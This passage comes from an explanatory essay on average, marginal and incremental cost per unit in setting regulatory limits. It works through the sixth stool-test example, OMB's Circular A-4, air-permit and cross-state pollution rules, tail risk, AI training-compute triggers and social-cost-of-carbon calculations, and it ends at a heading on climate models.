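# Average and marginal cost per unit in setting regulatory limits when extreme outcomes drive the benefits

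## Average, marginal and incremental cost per unit

When a government limits an activity that may do harm, such as emitting carbon dioxide or training very large artificial intelligence (AI) models, it has to decide how strict the limit should be. Analysts usually inform that decision with a single number per unit, such as dollars of damage per ton of carbon dioxide or dollars spent per death avoided. They can calculate an average, which is the total divided by the number of units, or a marginal figure, which is the amount one more unit would add. The two are often close enough that it matters little which one the regulator uses, but in a well-known case from cancer screening they differ by a factor of about 19,000.

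Economics textbooks mostly recommend using marginal cost per unit. This advice is easiest to follow when each unit does a modest, measurable amount of harm, and harder when most of a limit's benefit comes from avoiding a rare catastrophe. Some economists see climate change this way, and many people who worry about advanced AI see AI this way.

### Damage and control cost

People use "cost per unit" for two quantities. *Damage per unit* is the expected harm to society from a unit of the activity, which is also the benefit of preventing that unit. *Control cost per unit* is what society gives up to prevent that unit, such as the price of a filter or the value of goods that a factory no longer makes.

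Suppose a ton of some pollutant does $80 of harm and a factory can avoid emitting it for $30. People could call either number "the cost of a ton". Preventing the ton brings a *net benefit* (total benefit minus total cost) of $50, but if the two numbers were swapped, prevention would lose $50. The social cost of carbon, which climate economists calculate as the present value of the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide, is a damage figure, while the price of capturing a ton at a power station is a control cost.

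The choice of unit also matters. Some figures give the cost per unit of activity (a ton, a medical test, an arithmetic operation) and others the cost per unit of result (a cancer found, a year of life gained, a percentage point off the probability of a disaster). A programme can be cheap per ton but very expensive per unit of risk removed if the tons it prevents posed little risk.

### The three figures

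Write q for the number of units that a programme prevents and C(q) for the total cost of preventing them.

- The *average figure* is C(q)/q, the total divided by all the units.
- The *marginal figure* is C′(q), the slope of the cost curve at q. In plain terms it is the cost of preventing one more unit, given that the programme already prevents q.
- The *incremental ratio* compares two options that are actually on the table. If the stricter one prevents q₂ units and the laxer one q₁, the ratio is [C(q₂) − C(q₁)] / (q₂ − q₁).

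If preventing q units costs C(q) = q² million dollars, then preventing 10 units costs $100 million, an average of $10 million per unit. The marginal cost is 2q, or $20 million per unit. Going from 10 units to 12 raises the total from $100 million to $144 million, so the incremental cost is $22 million per unit. As the increase in q shrinks, the incremental cost approaches the marginal cost, and when every unit costs the same to prevent, all three are equal. Similarly, if B(q) is the harm that the programme avoids, the average benefit per unit is B(q)/q and the marginal benefit is B′(q).

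Health economists work mainly with incremental ratios because real choices tend to come as a short list of options rather than a smooth curve. Graves, McKinnon and colleagues (2005) give an invented example in *Re-interpreting the data on the cost and effectiveness of population screening*. One treatment programme costs $145,000 and gains 150 years of life, an average of $967 per year of life gained. A bigger one costs $300,000 and gains 250 years, an average of $1,200. Choosing the bigger programme over the smaller one costs an extra $155,000 and gains an extra 100 years, so the incremental cost is $1,550 per year of life gained.

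Graves and colleagues then re-analysed real data from an earlier Australian study of bowel cancer screening by Bolin and co-workers, and the gap was much wider. Bolin had proposed a ceiling of about A$65,000 per year of life gained. Assuming a cancer stays detectable and curable for ten years, the most intensive programme (a yearly stool test plus a bowel X-ray every three years) cost an average of A$57,923 per year of life gained, which was below the ceiling. Compared with the next most intensive programme worth considering, it cost A$235,859 per extra year of life. Colonoscopy every ten years was also below the ceiling, at an average of A$44,438. But a bowel X-ray every five years gained 53 more years of life across the population and cost A$17 million less, so on these data there was no reason to choose colonoscopy.

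### The sixth stool test

The standard teaching example is a short paper that Neuhauser and Lewicki published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975. At the time, the American Cancer Society recommended screening for bowel cancer with six successive stool tests. Each test uses guaiac, a tree resin that changes colour in the presence of blood. People take up to six tests, stopping at the first positive result to go for a follow-up X-ray. Neuhauser and Lewicki calculated what each further test added.

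Baker (1999), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis*, a lecture for health economics students, rebuilds the calculation from its assumptions. In a population of 10,000, 72 people have cancer, and each test detects 11 cancers out of 12. Repeat tests are independent, so a cancer missed once still has an 11 in 12 chance of being detected next time. The chance of missing the same cancer in n tests is (1/12)ⁿ, which is one in 144 after two tests and one in 2,985,984 after six.

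| Tests | Total cost | Cancers found in all | Average cost per cancer | Cost of the last test | Cancers found by the last test | Marginal cost per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $77,550 | 66 | $1,175 | $77,550 | 66 | $1,175 |
| 2 | $107,756 | 71.5 | $1,507 | $30,206 | 5.5 | $5,492 |
| 3 | $130,283 | 71.9583 | $1,811 | $22,527 | 0.458 | $49,150 |
| 4 | $148,217 | 71.9965 | $2,059 | $17,934 | 0.038 | $469,545 |
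| 5 | $163,255 | 71.9997 | $2,267 | $15,038 | 0.003 | $4,724,666 |
| 6 | $175,749 | 72 | $2,441 | $12,494 | 0.0003 | $47,104,652 |

(Baker's rounding differs a little from the original. Graves and colleagues quote the 1975 paper's average as $2,451, with the same $47 million for the step from the fifth test to the sixth.)

Both columns of cost per cancer come from the same data. The average stays low because the first test finds 66 of the 72 cancers, and those 66 remain in the denominator however many tests follow. The marginal cost of the sixth test counts only the additional cancers it finds. That test costs $12,494 for the whole group and finds about 0.00027 of a cancer, or one for every 38 million people screened, which works out to $47 million per cancer. Each person in the programme pays about $1.25 for the sixth test, which lowers their chance of having an undetected cancer by one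 in 38 million.

The table also shows why the unit matters. The marginal cost per round of testing falls with each round, from $77,550 to $12,494, because people who test positive drop out, but the marginal cost per cancer found rises 40,000-fold.

A health service that would pay up to $50,000 to find a cancer would stop after three tests if it used the marginal column, but would approve all six if it used the average column. According to Baker, the American Cancer Society recommended fewer tests after the article appeared.

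An incremental ratio depends on which two options the analyst compares. Going from one test to six costs $98,199 and finds six more cancers, or roughly $16,400 each. Going from two tests to six costs about $136,000 per extra cancer. Only the comparison of five tests with six gives $47 million per extra cancer. An advocate of six tests could therefore produce a fairly modest incremental ratio by leaving out the intermediate options.

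### How firm the $47 million is

Brown and Burrows (1990) disputed the figure in *The sixth stool guaiac test: $47 Million that never was*. In the same issue of the *Journal of Health Economics*, Gatsonis (1990), in *The long debate on the sixth guaiac test*, called for the discussion to move on to new ground.

The arithmetic is sound, so any doubt has to concern what went into it, and the weakest input is the 11 in 12. *Impact of systematic false-negative test results*, a simulation study of stool-blood screening, cites estimates of the test's sensitivity (the share of cancers that it detects) ranging from 26 percent to about 80 percent, and runs its own model at 30, 50 and 80. For advanced neoplasia, a wider category that includes some growths that are not yet cancer, AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals* gives 23.9 percent for testing at home and 4.9 percent for a single sample taken in a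 doctor's office. It is easy to put lower sensitivities into the 1975 calculation, leaving the 72 cancers and Baker's costs as they are:

| Share of cancers that one test detects | Average cost per cancer, six tests | Marginal cost per cancer, sixth test |
|---|---|---|
| 11 in 12 | $2,441 | $47,100,000 |
| 80% | $2,441 | $678,000 |
| 50% | $2,480 | $11,100 |
| 30% | $2,766 | $3,440 |

The average hardly moves. The marginal figure falls by a factor of more than 13,000, and in the bottom row the sixth test is slightly *cheaper* per cancer than the first one, which would cost about $3,590. (A less sensitive test leaves more cancers for the later rounds to find.)

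The other doubtful input is the assumption that repeated tests are independent. Some tumours may never bleed, and repeating the test does not help find them. *Impact of systematic false-negative test results* describes 184 patients with bowel cancer who gave samples on three consecutive days. The first day's samples were positive for 125 of them. If every tumour had the same chance of bleeding on any day, about 6 patients should have had three negatives, but 17 did. The best fit to the data is that 8 percent of the cancers never bleed. These patients took a different kind of stool test and more than half already had symptoms, so the percentage may not carry over to healthy people taking the guaiac test.

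The sixth test has a higher marginal cost if some cancers never bleed, because repeating the test can't find them. If a single test still detects 11 in 12 cancers but 24 percent of the misses are permanent (the share that fits the 184 patients), the marginal cost rises from $47 million to about $168 million. If the detection rate is also lowered to the patients' first-day rate of 68 percent, the marginal cost falls to about $200,000, while the average cost is still only about $2,650.

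The marginal cost is the relevant figure for deciding on the sixth test, but it is much less certain than the average cost. It depends on how many more cases the test detects after five negative results, and hardly any cases exist to check that estimate against. The average depends mainly on the first couple of tests, whose results any screening programme can observe. The same trade-off between relevance and certainty applies to emitting carbon dioxide or training AI models, where estimates are even harder to check because there is only one planet to observe.

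### Caps and trigger thresholds

A *cap* is a limit that an activity may not exceed. A *trigger threshold* is a level above which the activity is still allowed but duties such as reporting or testing apply. If a city forbids any factory to emit more than 1,000 tons of a gas per year, it has set a cap. If it instead requires every factory above 1,000 tons to install monitors and file an annual report, it has set a trigger, and a factory that complies may emit 5,000 tons. Laws that refer to the amount of computation used to train an AI model, such as the European Union's AI Act, mostly use it as a trigger.

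A 1,000-ton threshold can therefore have very different costs and benefits as a cap on emissions than as a trigger for monitoring and reporting. Under a cap, the control cost is what factories spend or forgo to get below 1,000 tons, and the benefit is the damage that the avoided emissions would have caused. Under a trigger, the control cost is monitors and paperwork, plus whatever some factories spend on staying at 999 tons to avoid them. The benefit depends on whether anyone uses the report, for example an inspector who reads it and finds a leak. A figure for damage per ton is directly relevant to a cap, but it is of little use for a trigger until somebody estimates how much harm the monitoring and reporting prevent.

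### Two meanings of "the tail"

Statisticians call the far end of a distribution its tail. The claim that a regulation's benefits are "in the tail" is ambiguous, because it can refer to either of two commonly used distributions.

One is the distribution of possible outcomes. Imagine 1,000 equal factories around a lake. In most futures their combined waste does little harm, but there is a one in a hundred chance that it permanently destroys the fishery. Nearly all the benefit of a limit comes from reducing that chance. Benefits that come mostly from avoiding rare, extreme outcomes are *tail-driven*.

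The other is the distribution of sizes among the people or firms that carry on the activity. If ten of the 1,000 factories produce 80 percent of the waste, most of the harm comes from a few very large actors, but it may not be rare or uncertain, since the same ten do the same damage every year. A size threshold works well here because it can cover the ten and exempt the other 990. It is useless around the first lake, where all the factories are the same size and the danger comes from their combined waste.

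Harm can be concentrated both in rare, extreme outcomes and among a few actors. This would be true of AI if only a handful of companies can afford to train the most capable models and those models carry most of whatever risk of catastrophe there is. Both kinds of concentration still have to be argued for in each case, because evidence that a few firms do most of the training is not evidence that the harm is rare and extreme, or vice versa.

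### Expected loss, fat tails and present value

*Expected loss* is the probability of each possible outcome times its loss, added up over all outcomes. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10 billion has an expected loss of $10 million. A rare outcome can account for most of the sum. Suppose an activity does $10 million of damage in each of 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining one. The ordinary years contribute $9.9 million to the expected annual loss and the catastrophic year contributes $100 million, so about 91 percent of the total comes from an event that most people in the industry will never see.

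Expected loss treats a small chance of ruin as equal to a small, certain payment. Most people would rather make the payment, so they buy insurance and pay more for it than they expect to claim. Baker criticises the whole practice of counting cost per cancer found because a screening test reduces the risk of everyone who takes it, and people who dislike risk may value that reduction at more than the expected number of cancers would suggest.

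For a catastrophe of fixed size L whose probability p(a), the *risk curve*, depends on the level of activity a, the expected loss is p(a) × L. The marginal damage of one more unit is p′(a) × L, so it depends on the slope of the risk curve at the current level of activity. The curve can be flat even where the risk is high.

How much the extremes matter depends on how quickly their probability falls as they get larger. In a *thin-tailed* distribution it falls very fast. Adult height, for example, roughly follows the normal curve, on which about one observation in 44 lies more than two standard deviations above the mean, one in 32,000 more than four, and one in a billion more than six, so someone designing a doorway can ignore the possibility of a person five metres tall. In a *fat-tailed* distribution the probability falls slowly, often as a power of the size. Suppose the chance of a loss above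 $1 billion is 1 percent and each tenfold increase in size cuts the chance by a factor of ten, so that a loss above $10 billion has a chance of 0.1 percent and one above $100 billion a chance of 0.01 percent. Then losses between $1 billion and $10 billion add as much to the expected loss as losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and each further tenfold band adds the same amount again. The expected loss is therefore infinite unless something caps the possible loss, and any estimate of it depends mostly on the largest loss the analyst includes.

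The *present value* of a future amount of money is what it is worth today. Analysts calculate it by dividing an amount that arrives in t years by (1 + r)ᵗ, where r is the yearly discount rate. The choice of rate can change the present value of harms a century away more than tenfold. A million dollars of damage 100 years from now has a present value of about $138,000 at 2 percent and about $7,600 at 5 percent.

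### Training compute

Developers build a modern AI model by running a very large number of calculations that gradually adjust its internal numbers, called *parameters*, to fit a body of data. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP per second is a different unit, which measures a chip's speed. For the language models behind today's chatbots, a common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter for every token of training text, where a token is a word or part of one. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations per second without a pause, would take about a week to train it.

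No one can usefully estimate the harm from a single extra FLOP, so a marginal figure for compute has to refer to a larger step, such as another 10²⁴ FLOP or a doubling. Every per-unit figure for AI also depends on how the compute is divided. A given quantity may be harmless when a thousand small projects share it and dangerous when one developer puts all of it into a single model, whereas a ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it is emitted.

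## The case for marginal figures in regulatory analysis

A regulator who sets a limit is choosing between that limit and others that are a little stricter or laxer. Most of the units prevented under one of these limits would be prevented under all of them, so those units don't affect the choice. Economists therefore look at the units that some of the limits would prevent and others would allow, and ask how much harm those units would do and how much it would cost to prevent them.

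### Where net benefit is greatest

As before, let q be the number of units that a limit prevents, B(q) the harm it avoids and C(q) its cost. Net benefit is

N(q) = B(q) − C(q)

and preventing one more unit changes it by B′(q) − C′(q). Tightening the limit pays as long as the next unit would do more damage than it costs to prevent. Net benefit is greatest at the q where

B′(q) = C′(q)

or, in words, where marginal damage equals marginal control cost.

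The rule works only if the extra benefit falls relative to the extra cost as the limit tightens (B″(q) < C″(q) near the solution). Pollution control usually meets this condition because firms use their cheapest measures first. Where it fails, the limit at which marginal benefit equals marginal cost can be the worst one instead of the best. If the two marginal curves cross several times, the regulator has to compare total net benefit at each crossing and at the loosest and strictest possible limits.

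Suppose that preventing q units costs C(q) = q² million dollars, as in the previous section, and avoids 30q − q²/2 million dollars of harm.

| Units prevented | Total benefit | Total cost | Benefit per dollar of cost | Net benefit | Marginal benefit | Marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $29.5m | $1m | 29.5 | $28.5m | $29m | $2m |
| 5 | $137.5m | $25m | 5.5 | $112.5m | $25m | $10m |
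| 10 | $250m | $100m | 2.5 | $150m | $20m | $20m |
| 15 | $337.5m | $225m | 1.5 | $112.5m | $15m | $30m |
| 20 | $400m | $400m | 1.0 | $0 | $10m | $40m |

The limit with the highest net benefit prevents 10 units. An agency that chose the row with the highest ratio of benefit to cost would prevent one unit and give up $121.5 million of net benefit. An agency that kept tightening the limit as long as the average benefit exceeded the average cost would prevent 20 units, and the last 10 would cost $300 million while preventing $150 million of harm.

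Regulators still need totals and averages to decide whether to regulate at all. Suppose any limit in this example also needs an inspectorate that costs $200 million, however strict the limit is. The marginal costs don't change, so 10 units is still the best limit. But the programme now costs $300 million and brings $250 million of benefits, so the regulator would do better not to set a limit.

### Counting a catastrophe at the margin

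A marginal figure can account for catastrophes even though no single unit causes one, because one more unit can slightly raise the probability of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and one more unit raises its probability by one in ten million, that unit does $1 million of expected damage.

With risk curve p(a) and loss L, as in the previous section,

marginal damage = p′(a)L

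average damage = p(a)L/a.

If disasters of many sizes are possible, the marginal figure is the sum of p′(a)L over all of them, so it includes the whole tail. The same reasoning applies to a risk-averse society if it replaces L with the amount it would pay to eliminate the danger, divided by the danger's probability, which is larger than L.

The gap between average and marginal damage depends on how risk rises with activity. Suppose 100 units of activity raise the probability of the $10 trillion catastrophe from zero to 1 percent. The expected loss is $100 billion, an average of $1 billion per unit. Marginal damage is also $1 billion if risk rises in proportion to activity, but it is $2 billion if risk rises with the square of activity and $0.5 billion if risk rises with the square root. In general, if risk is proportional to activity raised to the power n, marginal damage is n times average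 damage.

The marginal figure also leaves out risk that the activity doesn't cause. Suppose 0.4 percentage points of the 1 percent risk would remain even if the activity stopped. Dividing the whole expected loss by 100 units gives $1 billion per unit, but $0.4 billion of that is damage no limit can prevent. An analyst can correct the average by subtracting the background risk first, if somebody has estimated it. The marginal figure doesn't need this correction when the background risk is constant, because a constant drops out of p′(a).

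Marginal analysis can therefore account for catastrophes in principle. But it requires the slope of the risk curve, which nobody has measured for a disaster that hasn't happened, and the slope only describes small changes. If all the danger arises when activity passes 80 units and activity is now at 100, preventing one unit avoids no harm, so the marginal damage is zero. A cut of more than 20 units would avoid the entire $100 billion. An analyst would see this by comparing 100 units with 79, but not by comparing only neighbouring limits.

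### Circular A-4

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews major federal regulations, has asked agencies to reason at the margin since at least 2003. In Circular A-4, the instructions it issued that year on how to analyse a regulation, it told analysts to measure the extra benefits and costs of successively stricter options to find the one with the greatest net benefit. It advised them not to use the ratio of benefits to costs as a measure of net benefit, and to treat cost-effectiveness results based on averages with great care, because the option with the lowest cost per unit may not be the best. It asked agencies choosing among several levels of strictness to calculate the cost per unit of each one twice, once against doing nothing and once against the next option.

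Nearly all of this remains in OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023), a much longer revision. OMB broadened the warning about averages to cover cost-effectiveness ratios in general. It also added that benefit-cost ratios are hard to trust because they depend on how analysts classify harmful side effects. Suppose a rule brings $200 million of benefits, costs $100 million and has harmful side effects worth $50 million. An analyst who adds the harm to the costs gets a ratio of 1.33, and one who subtracts it from the benefits gets 1.5. The net benefit is $50 million either way. Blomquist, in *Advice on Guidance*, his peer review of the draft, lists the warning about ratios among his favourite points to teach.

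OMB made a larger change in 2023, when it said that agencies need not do cost-effectiveness analysis and encouraged them to put benefits and costs in dollars and compare those instead. In 2003 it had asked for cost-effectiveness analysis, where practicable, in every major rulemaking whose main benefits were to health and safety. The 2023 guidance also cut the standard discount rate to 2 percent, from the earlier pair of 3 and 7 percent, which matters more for harm in the distant future than any of the advice on ratios. At 2 percent, damage a century from now has nearly three times the present value it has at 3 percent, and about 120 times the value it has at 7 percent.

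According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the revision applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024, and to most final rules only from January 1, 2025. President Trump ordered its withdrawal that month, and on February 12 OMB rescinded it and reinstated the 2003 text. OMB's published list of memoranda shows no later change to Circular A-4 up to June 24, 2026, so the 2003 version appears to be in force. Cordes, another of the 2023 peer reviewers, still favours an update, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026). The reversal made little practical difference to the advice on averages and increments, which is almost the same in both versions.

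### Dollars per ton in air permits

American air permits apply similar reasoning to a single factory. Under the Clean Air Act, a company that wants to build a large new source of pollution in an area with acceptable air has to use the "best available control technology". The permitting agency, usually a state, decides case by case what that is. Many agencies follow a "top-down" method from a draft manual on new source review that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote in 1990 and never made final:

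1. List every technology that could control the pollutant.
2. Strike out those that would not work at this plant.
3. Rank the rest by how much pollution they remove.
4. Starting with the strictest, ask whether its cost, energy use or environmental side effects justify rejecting it. If they do, move to the next.
5. Base the permit limit on the strictest technology that remains.

To judge cost in the fourth step, the applicant first converts each technology's price into a yearly amount. At an interest rate of 7 percent over 20 years, each dollar of equipment costs about 9.4 cents a year. A device that costs $17 million to install and $1 million a year to run costs about $2.6 million a year in total. The applicant then uses the annual costs and the tons removed to calculate each technology's average cost per ton and its incremental cost per ton over the next less strict technology.

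The table shows a hypothetical plant that would emit 1,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year without controls. The figures in the last column are based on $5,000 of damage per ton.

| Technology | Tons removed | Annual cost | Average per ton | Incremental per ton | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better burners | 500 | $0.5m | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2.0m |
| Small catalyst | 800 | $1.4m | $1,750 | $3,000 | $2.6m |
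| Large catalyst | 900 | $2.6m | $2,889 | $12,000 | $1.9m |

The small catalyst is the best choice. A regulator who chose the technology with the lowest average cost would stop at better burners. A regulator who chose the strictest technology with an average cost below $5,000 would pick the large catalyst, which has the lowest net benefit of the three because each of its last 100 tons costs $12,000 to remove and would have done $5,000 of damage.

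EPA nevertheless warned agencies in the 1990 manual against focusing too heavily on the incremental figure. The warning makes sense because, as with the stool tests, the figure depends on which options the analyst compares. Suppose the company does not want to buy the large catalyst, so it adds to the analysis a medium one that removes 890 tons for $2.2 million. The incremental cost of the large catalyst then rises from $12,000 to $40,000 per ton, although the catalyst itself has not changed.

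Permit reviews also tend to leave out the damage half of the marginal rule. Agencies mostly compare a control's cost per ton with what similar plants have paid before. The theory calls for comparing it with the damage avoided, which is $5,000 in the example, but a permit file may not contain that figure.

### The Cross-State Air Pollution Rule

In 2011 EPA used marginal control costs on a much larger scale in the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, which divided the necessary pollution cuts among more than two dozen upwind states. Wind carries pollution from power plants across state lines, and the Clean Air Act's "good neighbor" provision prohibits upwind states from contributing significantly to a downwind state's failure to meet national air-quality standards.

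The agency first excluded states whose pollution added less than 1 percent of the relevant air quality standard at every downwind problem area. For each remaining state, it estimated how far emissions would fall if power plants used every measure costing up to $500 per ton, and then up to higher amounts. It modelled how much the air downwind would improve at each cost level and looked for the level beyond which further spending achieved little. It chose $500 per ton for nitrogen oxides in every state. It chose the same figure for sulphur dioxide in one group of states, but raised it to $2,300 from 2014 in a second group, whose emissions still caused problems downwind after the cheaper measures. The agency set each state's budget at the emissions that would remain at the chosen cost, and let power plants trade allowances within limits.

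EPA had a sound economic reason for using the same dollar level across states. If the last ton prevented in Ohio costs $2,000 and the next ton in Indiana would cost $300, preventing one more ton in Indiana and one fewer in Ohio saves $1,700 without changing total emissions. Such savings are possible until the marginal control cost is the same everywhere. But a ton emitted close to a polluted city does more harm than one that mostly blows out to sea, so the cheapest way to cut tons is not necessarily the cheapest way to clean the air. OMB similarly warns against counting tons of different pollutants together if preventing them doesn't bring the same health benefits.

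Finding the level where cuts become expensive is also different from setting marginal damage equal to marginal control cost, because expensive cuts may still be worthwhile if the damage per ton is high. EPA estimated that the rule would bring $120 billion to $280 billion of benefits a year from 2014, at least 150 times its annual cost of about $0.8 billion. That ratio is an average, so it doesn't show whether preventing the next ton was worthwhile. However, most of the benefit came from reducing fine-particle pollution, whose health damage EPA treats as roughly proportional to its concentration. The last ton was therefore probably almost as harmful as the average one, and the added benefits of a stricter rule might well have exceeded its added costs.

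The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down in 2012, partly because it thought each state's cuts had to be proportional to its own contribution to the pollution downwind. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–2 in *EPA v. EME Homer City Generation* (2014). Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that proportional shares don't work when each upwind state pollutes several downwind states by different amounts and each downwind state receives pollution from several upwind states. A share that is right for one downwind state is too big or too small for another. Congress had not said how to divide responsibility in such cases, so EPA could reasonably use cost. She considered the result fair as well as efficient, because states that had done little in the past still had plenty of cheap cuts to make and would have to make them. Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that Congress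 had written about amounts of pollution and had not mentioned the cost of removing it.

The majority limited the method in two ways. EPA may not make a state cut more than is needed for every downwind state it affects to meet the standard, however cheap the extra cuts are. Nor may it push a state's contribution below the 1 percent level that would have excluded the state from the rule. In 2015 the D.C. Circuit found that EPA had set some of 13 states' emissions budgets too low. EPA could therefore use marginal cost to divide the cuts among states, but the national air-quality standards limited the total it could require. The majority had also relied on *Chevron*, the doctrine that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court abandoned *Chevron* in 2024 but said that its past decisions upholding particular agency actions still stand.

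EPA's successor rule for the 2015 ozone standard, the Good Neighbor Plan of 2023, has fared worse. It covered power plants and, for the first time, other industrial sources in 23 states. EPA could impose the plan on a state only after rejecting that state's own plan. By the end of September 2023, court orders had led EPA to put the federal plan on hold in 12 of the 23 states, according to the timeline in Harvard EELP's *Air Transport Rules*. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended the plan while the litigation continued. The majority thought that EPA had not explained whether its cost-effectiveness analysis would give the same answer with fewer states. If EPA chooses a cost level by finding where the combined downwind improvement tapers off, that level could depend on which states take part. Justice Barrett wrote in dissent that EPA appeared to have set its emission limits from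 nationwide industry data, which would not change when a state left.

EPA extended the suspension nationwide in November 2024 and announced in March 2025 that it would roll the plan back. The D.C. Circuit put the main case on hold the next month. On January 30, 2026, EPA proposed to approve eight states' own plans, which would end their obligations under the 2015 standard. Harvard EELP's 2026 update still listed the federal plan as slated for rollback. The older trading programmes seem to have continued. PRIA's *EPA Sets 2025 Pollution Limits for Power Plants Nationwide* (2026) summarises an April 2026 notice in which EPA distributed 2025 allowances under the Cross-State rule.

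### When an agency has only averages

A practical objection is that agencies often don't have the curves needed to calculate marginal figures. An engineering contractor may price only one version of a rule, which gives a total and an average cost but no marginal cost. Pricing five versions costs more, and the strictest may require equipment that nobody has installed yet.

An average can still settle some cases. If each further unit costs more to prevent than the last and there are no fixed costs, the marginal cost is at least as high as the average. If each further unit also does less harm, the marginal benefit is at most as high as the average benefit. A limit whose average cost exceeds its average benefit is then certainly too strict. A limit that passes this test may also be too strict, because preventing the last units may cost more than it is worth, as with the sixth stool test. This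 reasoning can fail for catastrophes. If the risk falls by more with each successive unit prevented, the average understates the benefit of going further, and a limit that fails the test may be too *lax*.

Agencies can often do better than this without new data. Any agency that has calculated averages for two options already has the total costs and quantities it needs for an incremental ratio. When marginal cost is rising, that ratio lies between the marginal costs at the two options. In the permit example, the marginal cost at the small catalyst is therefore between $3,000 and $12,000 per ton. If a ton does $5,000 of damage, the agency can use these figures to choose among the three technologies, but it can't tell whether the ideal limit is slightly stricter or slightly laxer than the small catalyst. It could narrow the range by pricing one more technology on either side of the small catalyst.

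An incremental ratio cannot make up for an option the analyst left out or a missing estimate of damage. Missing damage estimates are a growing problem in American air policy. In a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, EPA said it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cleaner air while it considered other methods, because it thought such values had conveyed too much certainty. It will still count tons of emissions. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) points out that Congress mostly told EPA to set air standards without weighing costs against monetised health benefits, so the legal effect may be modest. But an analyst with only tons and control costs can calculate a cost of $12,000 per extra ton and cannot tell whether that is too much.

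OMB suggests a "threshold analysis" for cases where important benefits have not been given a dollar value. The analyst works out how large those benefits would have to be for the rule to break even. For a catastrophe with loss L, a stricter limit that costs an extra ΔC breaks even if it lowers the probability by ΔC/L. If the extra cost is $10 billion and the loss would be $10 trillion, the stricter limit has to lower the probability by at least 0.1 percentage points. People can argue about whether it would do so without first agreeing on the whole risk curve.

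Expert estimates may be too imprecise to show whether a stricter limit is worth its cost. Suppose experts put the risk at 1.0 percent under the laxer limit and 0.9 percent under the stricter one, each give or take 0.3 percentage points. The difference is exactly the 0.1 points needed to break even, but if the two errors are independent, its margin of error is about 0.4 points. The stricter limit could be worth far more than it costs, or it could even increase the risk. If the experts have made the same mistake in both estimates, the difference may be more reliable than either estimate. An error that adds 0.3 points to both, for example, cancels out. But if both estimates are five times too high, the stricter limit removes only 0.02 points of risk and costs five times what it is worth.

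## How climate models calculate the damage from one more ton

To apply the marginal rule to carbon dioxide, a regulator needs to know how much damage one more ton does. Nobody can measure that damage, because a single ton changes the world's temperature by far too little to detect and a good part of it stays in the air for centuries. Economists therefore calculate the damage with *integrated assessment models* (IAMs), computer models that link emissions, climate, economic damage and discounting. The result is the social cost of carbon (SCC).

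The US government took up the calculation after a federal appeals court sent back a fuel-economy rule in 2007. The court did so because the Department of Transportation had put no dollar value on the carbon dioxide the rule would prevent. According to the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon (2015), the court said the value was "certainly not zero". The administration set up this working group in 2009, with members from a dozen agencies and White House offices, so that they would all use the same figures.

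### Running the model twice

The basic method is to run a model once as it stands and once with some extra emissions, and compare. The working group set out the steps in *Social Cost of Carbon for Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2010). Slightly condensed, they are:

1. Choose a baseline, meaning a path for population, output and emissions over the next few centuries.
2. Calculate the temperature in each year of the baseline. Then use a *damage function*, a formula that turns warming into lost output or consumption, to find the damage in each year.
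3. Add a pulse of emissions in one year and leave the other years' emissions alone.
4. Recalculate temperature and damage for every later year.
5. Subtract the baseline damage from the damage with the pulse, year by year.
6. Discount the differences to a present value in the year of the pulse.
7. Divide by the size of the pulse.

If c⁰ₜ is the world's consumption t years after the pulse on the baseline, c¹ₜ is consumption with the pulse, r is the discount rate and E is the size of the pulse in tons, then

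SCC = (1/E) × Σₜ (c⁰ₜ − c¹ₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

The pulse can be much larger than a ton, as long as it is small compared with other emissions. Some models count tons of carbon instead of carbon dioxide. For these, the analyst also multiplies by 12/44, the share of carbon dioxide's weight that is carbon.

A simplified example has four periods of 25 years, each represented by a single year. Warming of T degrees Celsius reduces output by 0.3 × T² percent, so output falls 1.2 percent at 2°C and 2.7 percent at 3°C. Consumption falls by the full amount of the lost output. Emitting an extra one billion tons of carbon dioxide makes every period 0.0005°C warmer.

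| Years after the pulse | World output per year | Baseline warming | Baseline damage per year | Extra damage per year from the pulse | Present value for the whole period, at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $150 trillion | 1.5°C | $1.01 trillion | $0.675 billion | $8.1 billion |
| 50 | $200 trillion | 2.0°C | $2.40 trillion | $1.200 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 75 | $250 trillion | 2.5°C | $4.69 trillion | $1.875 billion | $5.1 billion |
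| 100 | $300 trillion | 3.0°C | $8.10 trillion | $2.700 billion | $3.5 billion |

In the third row, for instance, warming of 2.5°C costs $4,687.5 billion a year and warming of 2.5005°C costs about $1.9 billion more. Discounting the increase over 75 years at 3 percent divides it by 9.2, and multiplying by 25 years gives $5.1 billion. The four periods add up to $23.5 billion, and dividing by a billion tons gives an SCC of $23.50.

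At a discount rate of 2 percent, the same world has an SCC of about $41, and at 5 percent about $9. The discount rate also changes how much each period contributes to the SCC. The hottest period accounts for 42 percent of the extra damage in the table, but only 15 percent of the SCC at a 3 percent rate and less than 6 percent at a 5 percent rate. The working group found the same pattern in DICE, one of its three models. Years in which warming was 3°C or less contributed about 80 percent of DICE's SCC at a 5 percent rate, compared with about 45 percent at 2.5 percent. An analyst who picks a high rate therefore makes the SCC mostly reflect moderate warming, perhaps without meaning to.

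Extra damage grows down the table because the world becomes hotter and richer. A ton emitted later does more harm for the same reason. The working group's central figure rises from $42 for a ton emitted in 2020 to $69 for one emitted in 2050.

### DICE, PAGE, FUND and GIVE

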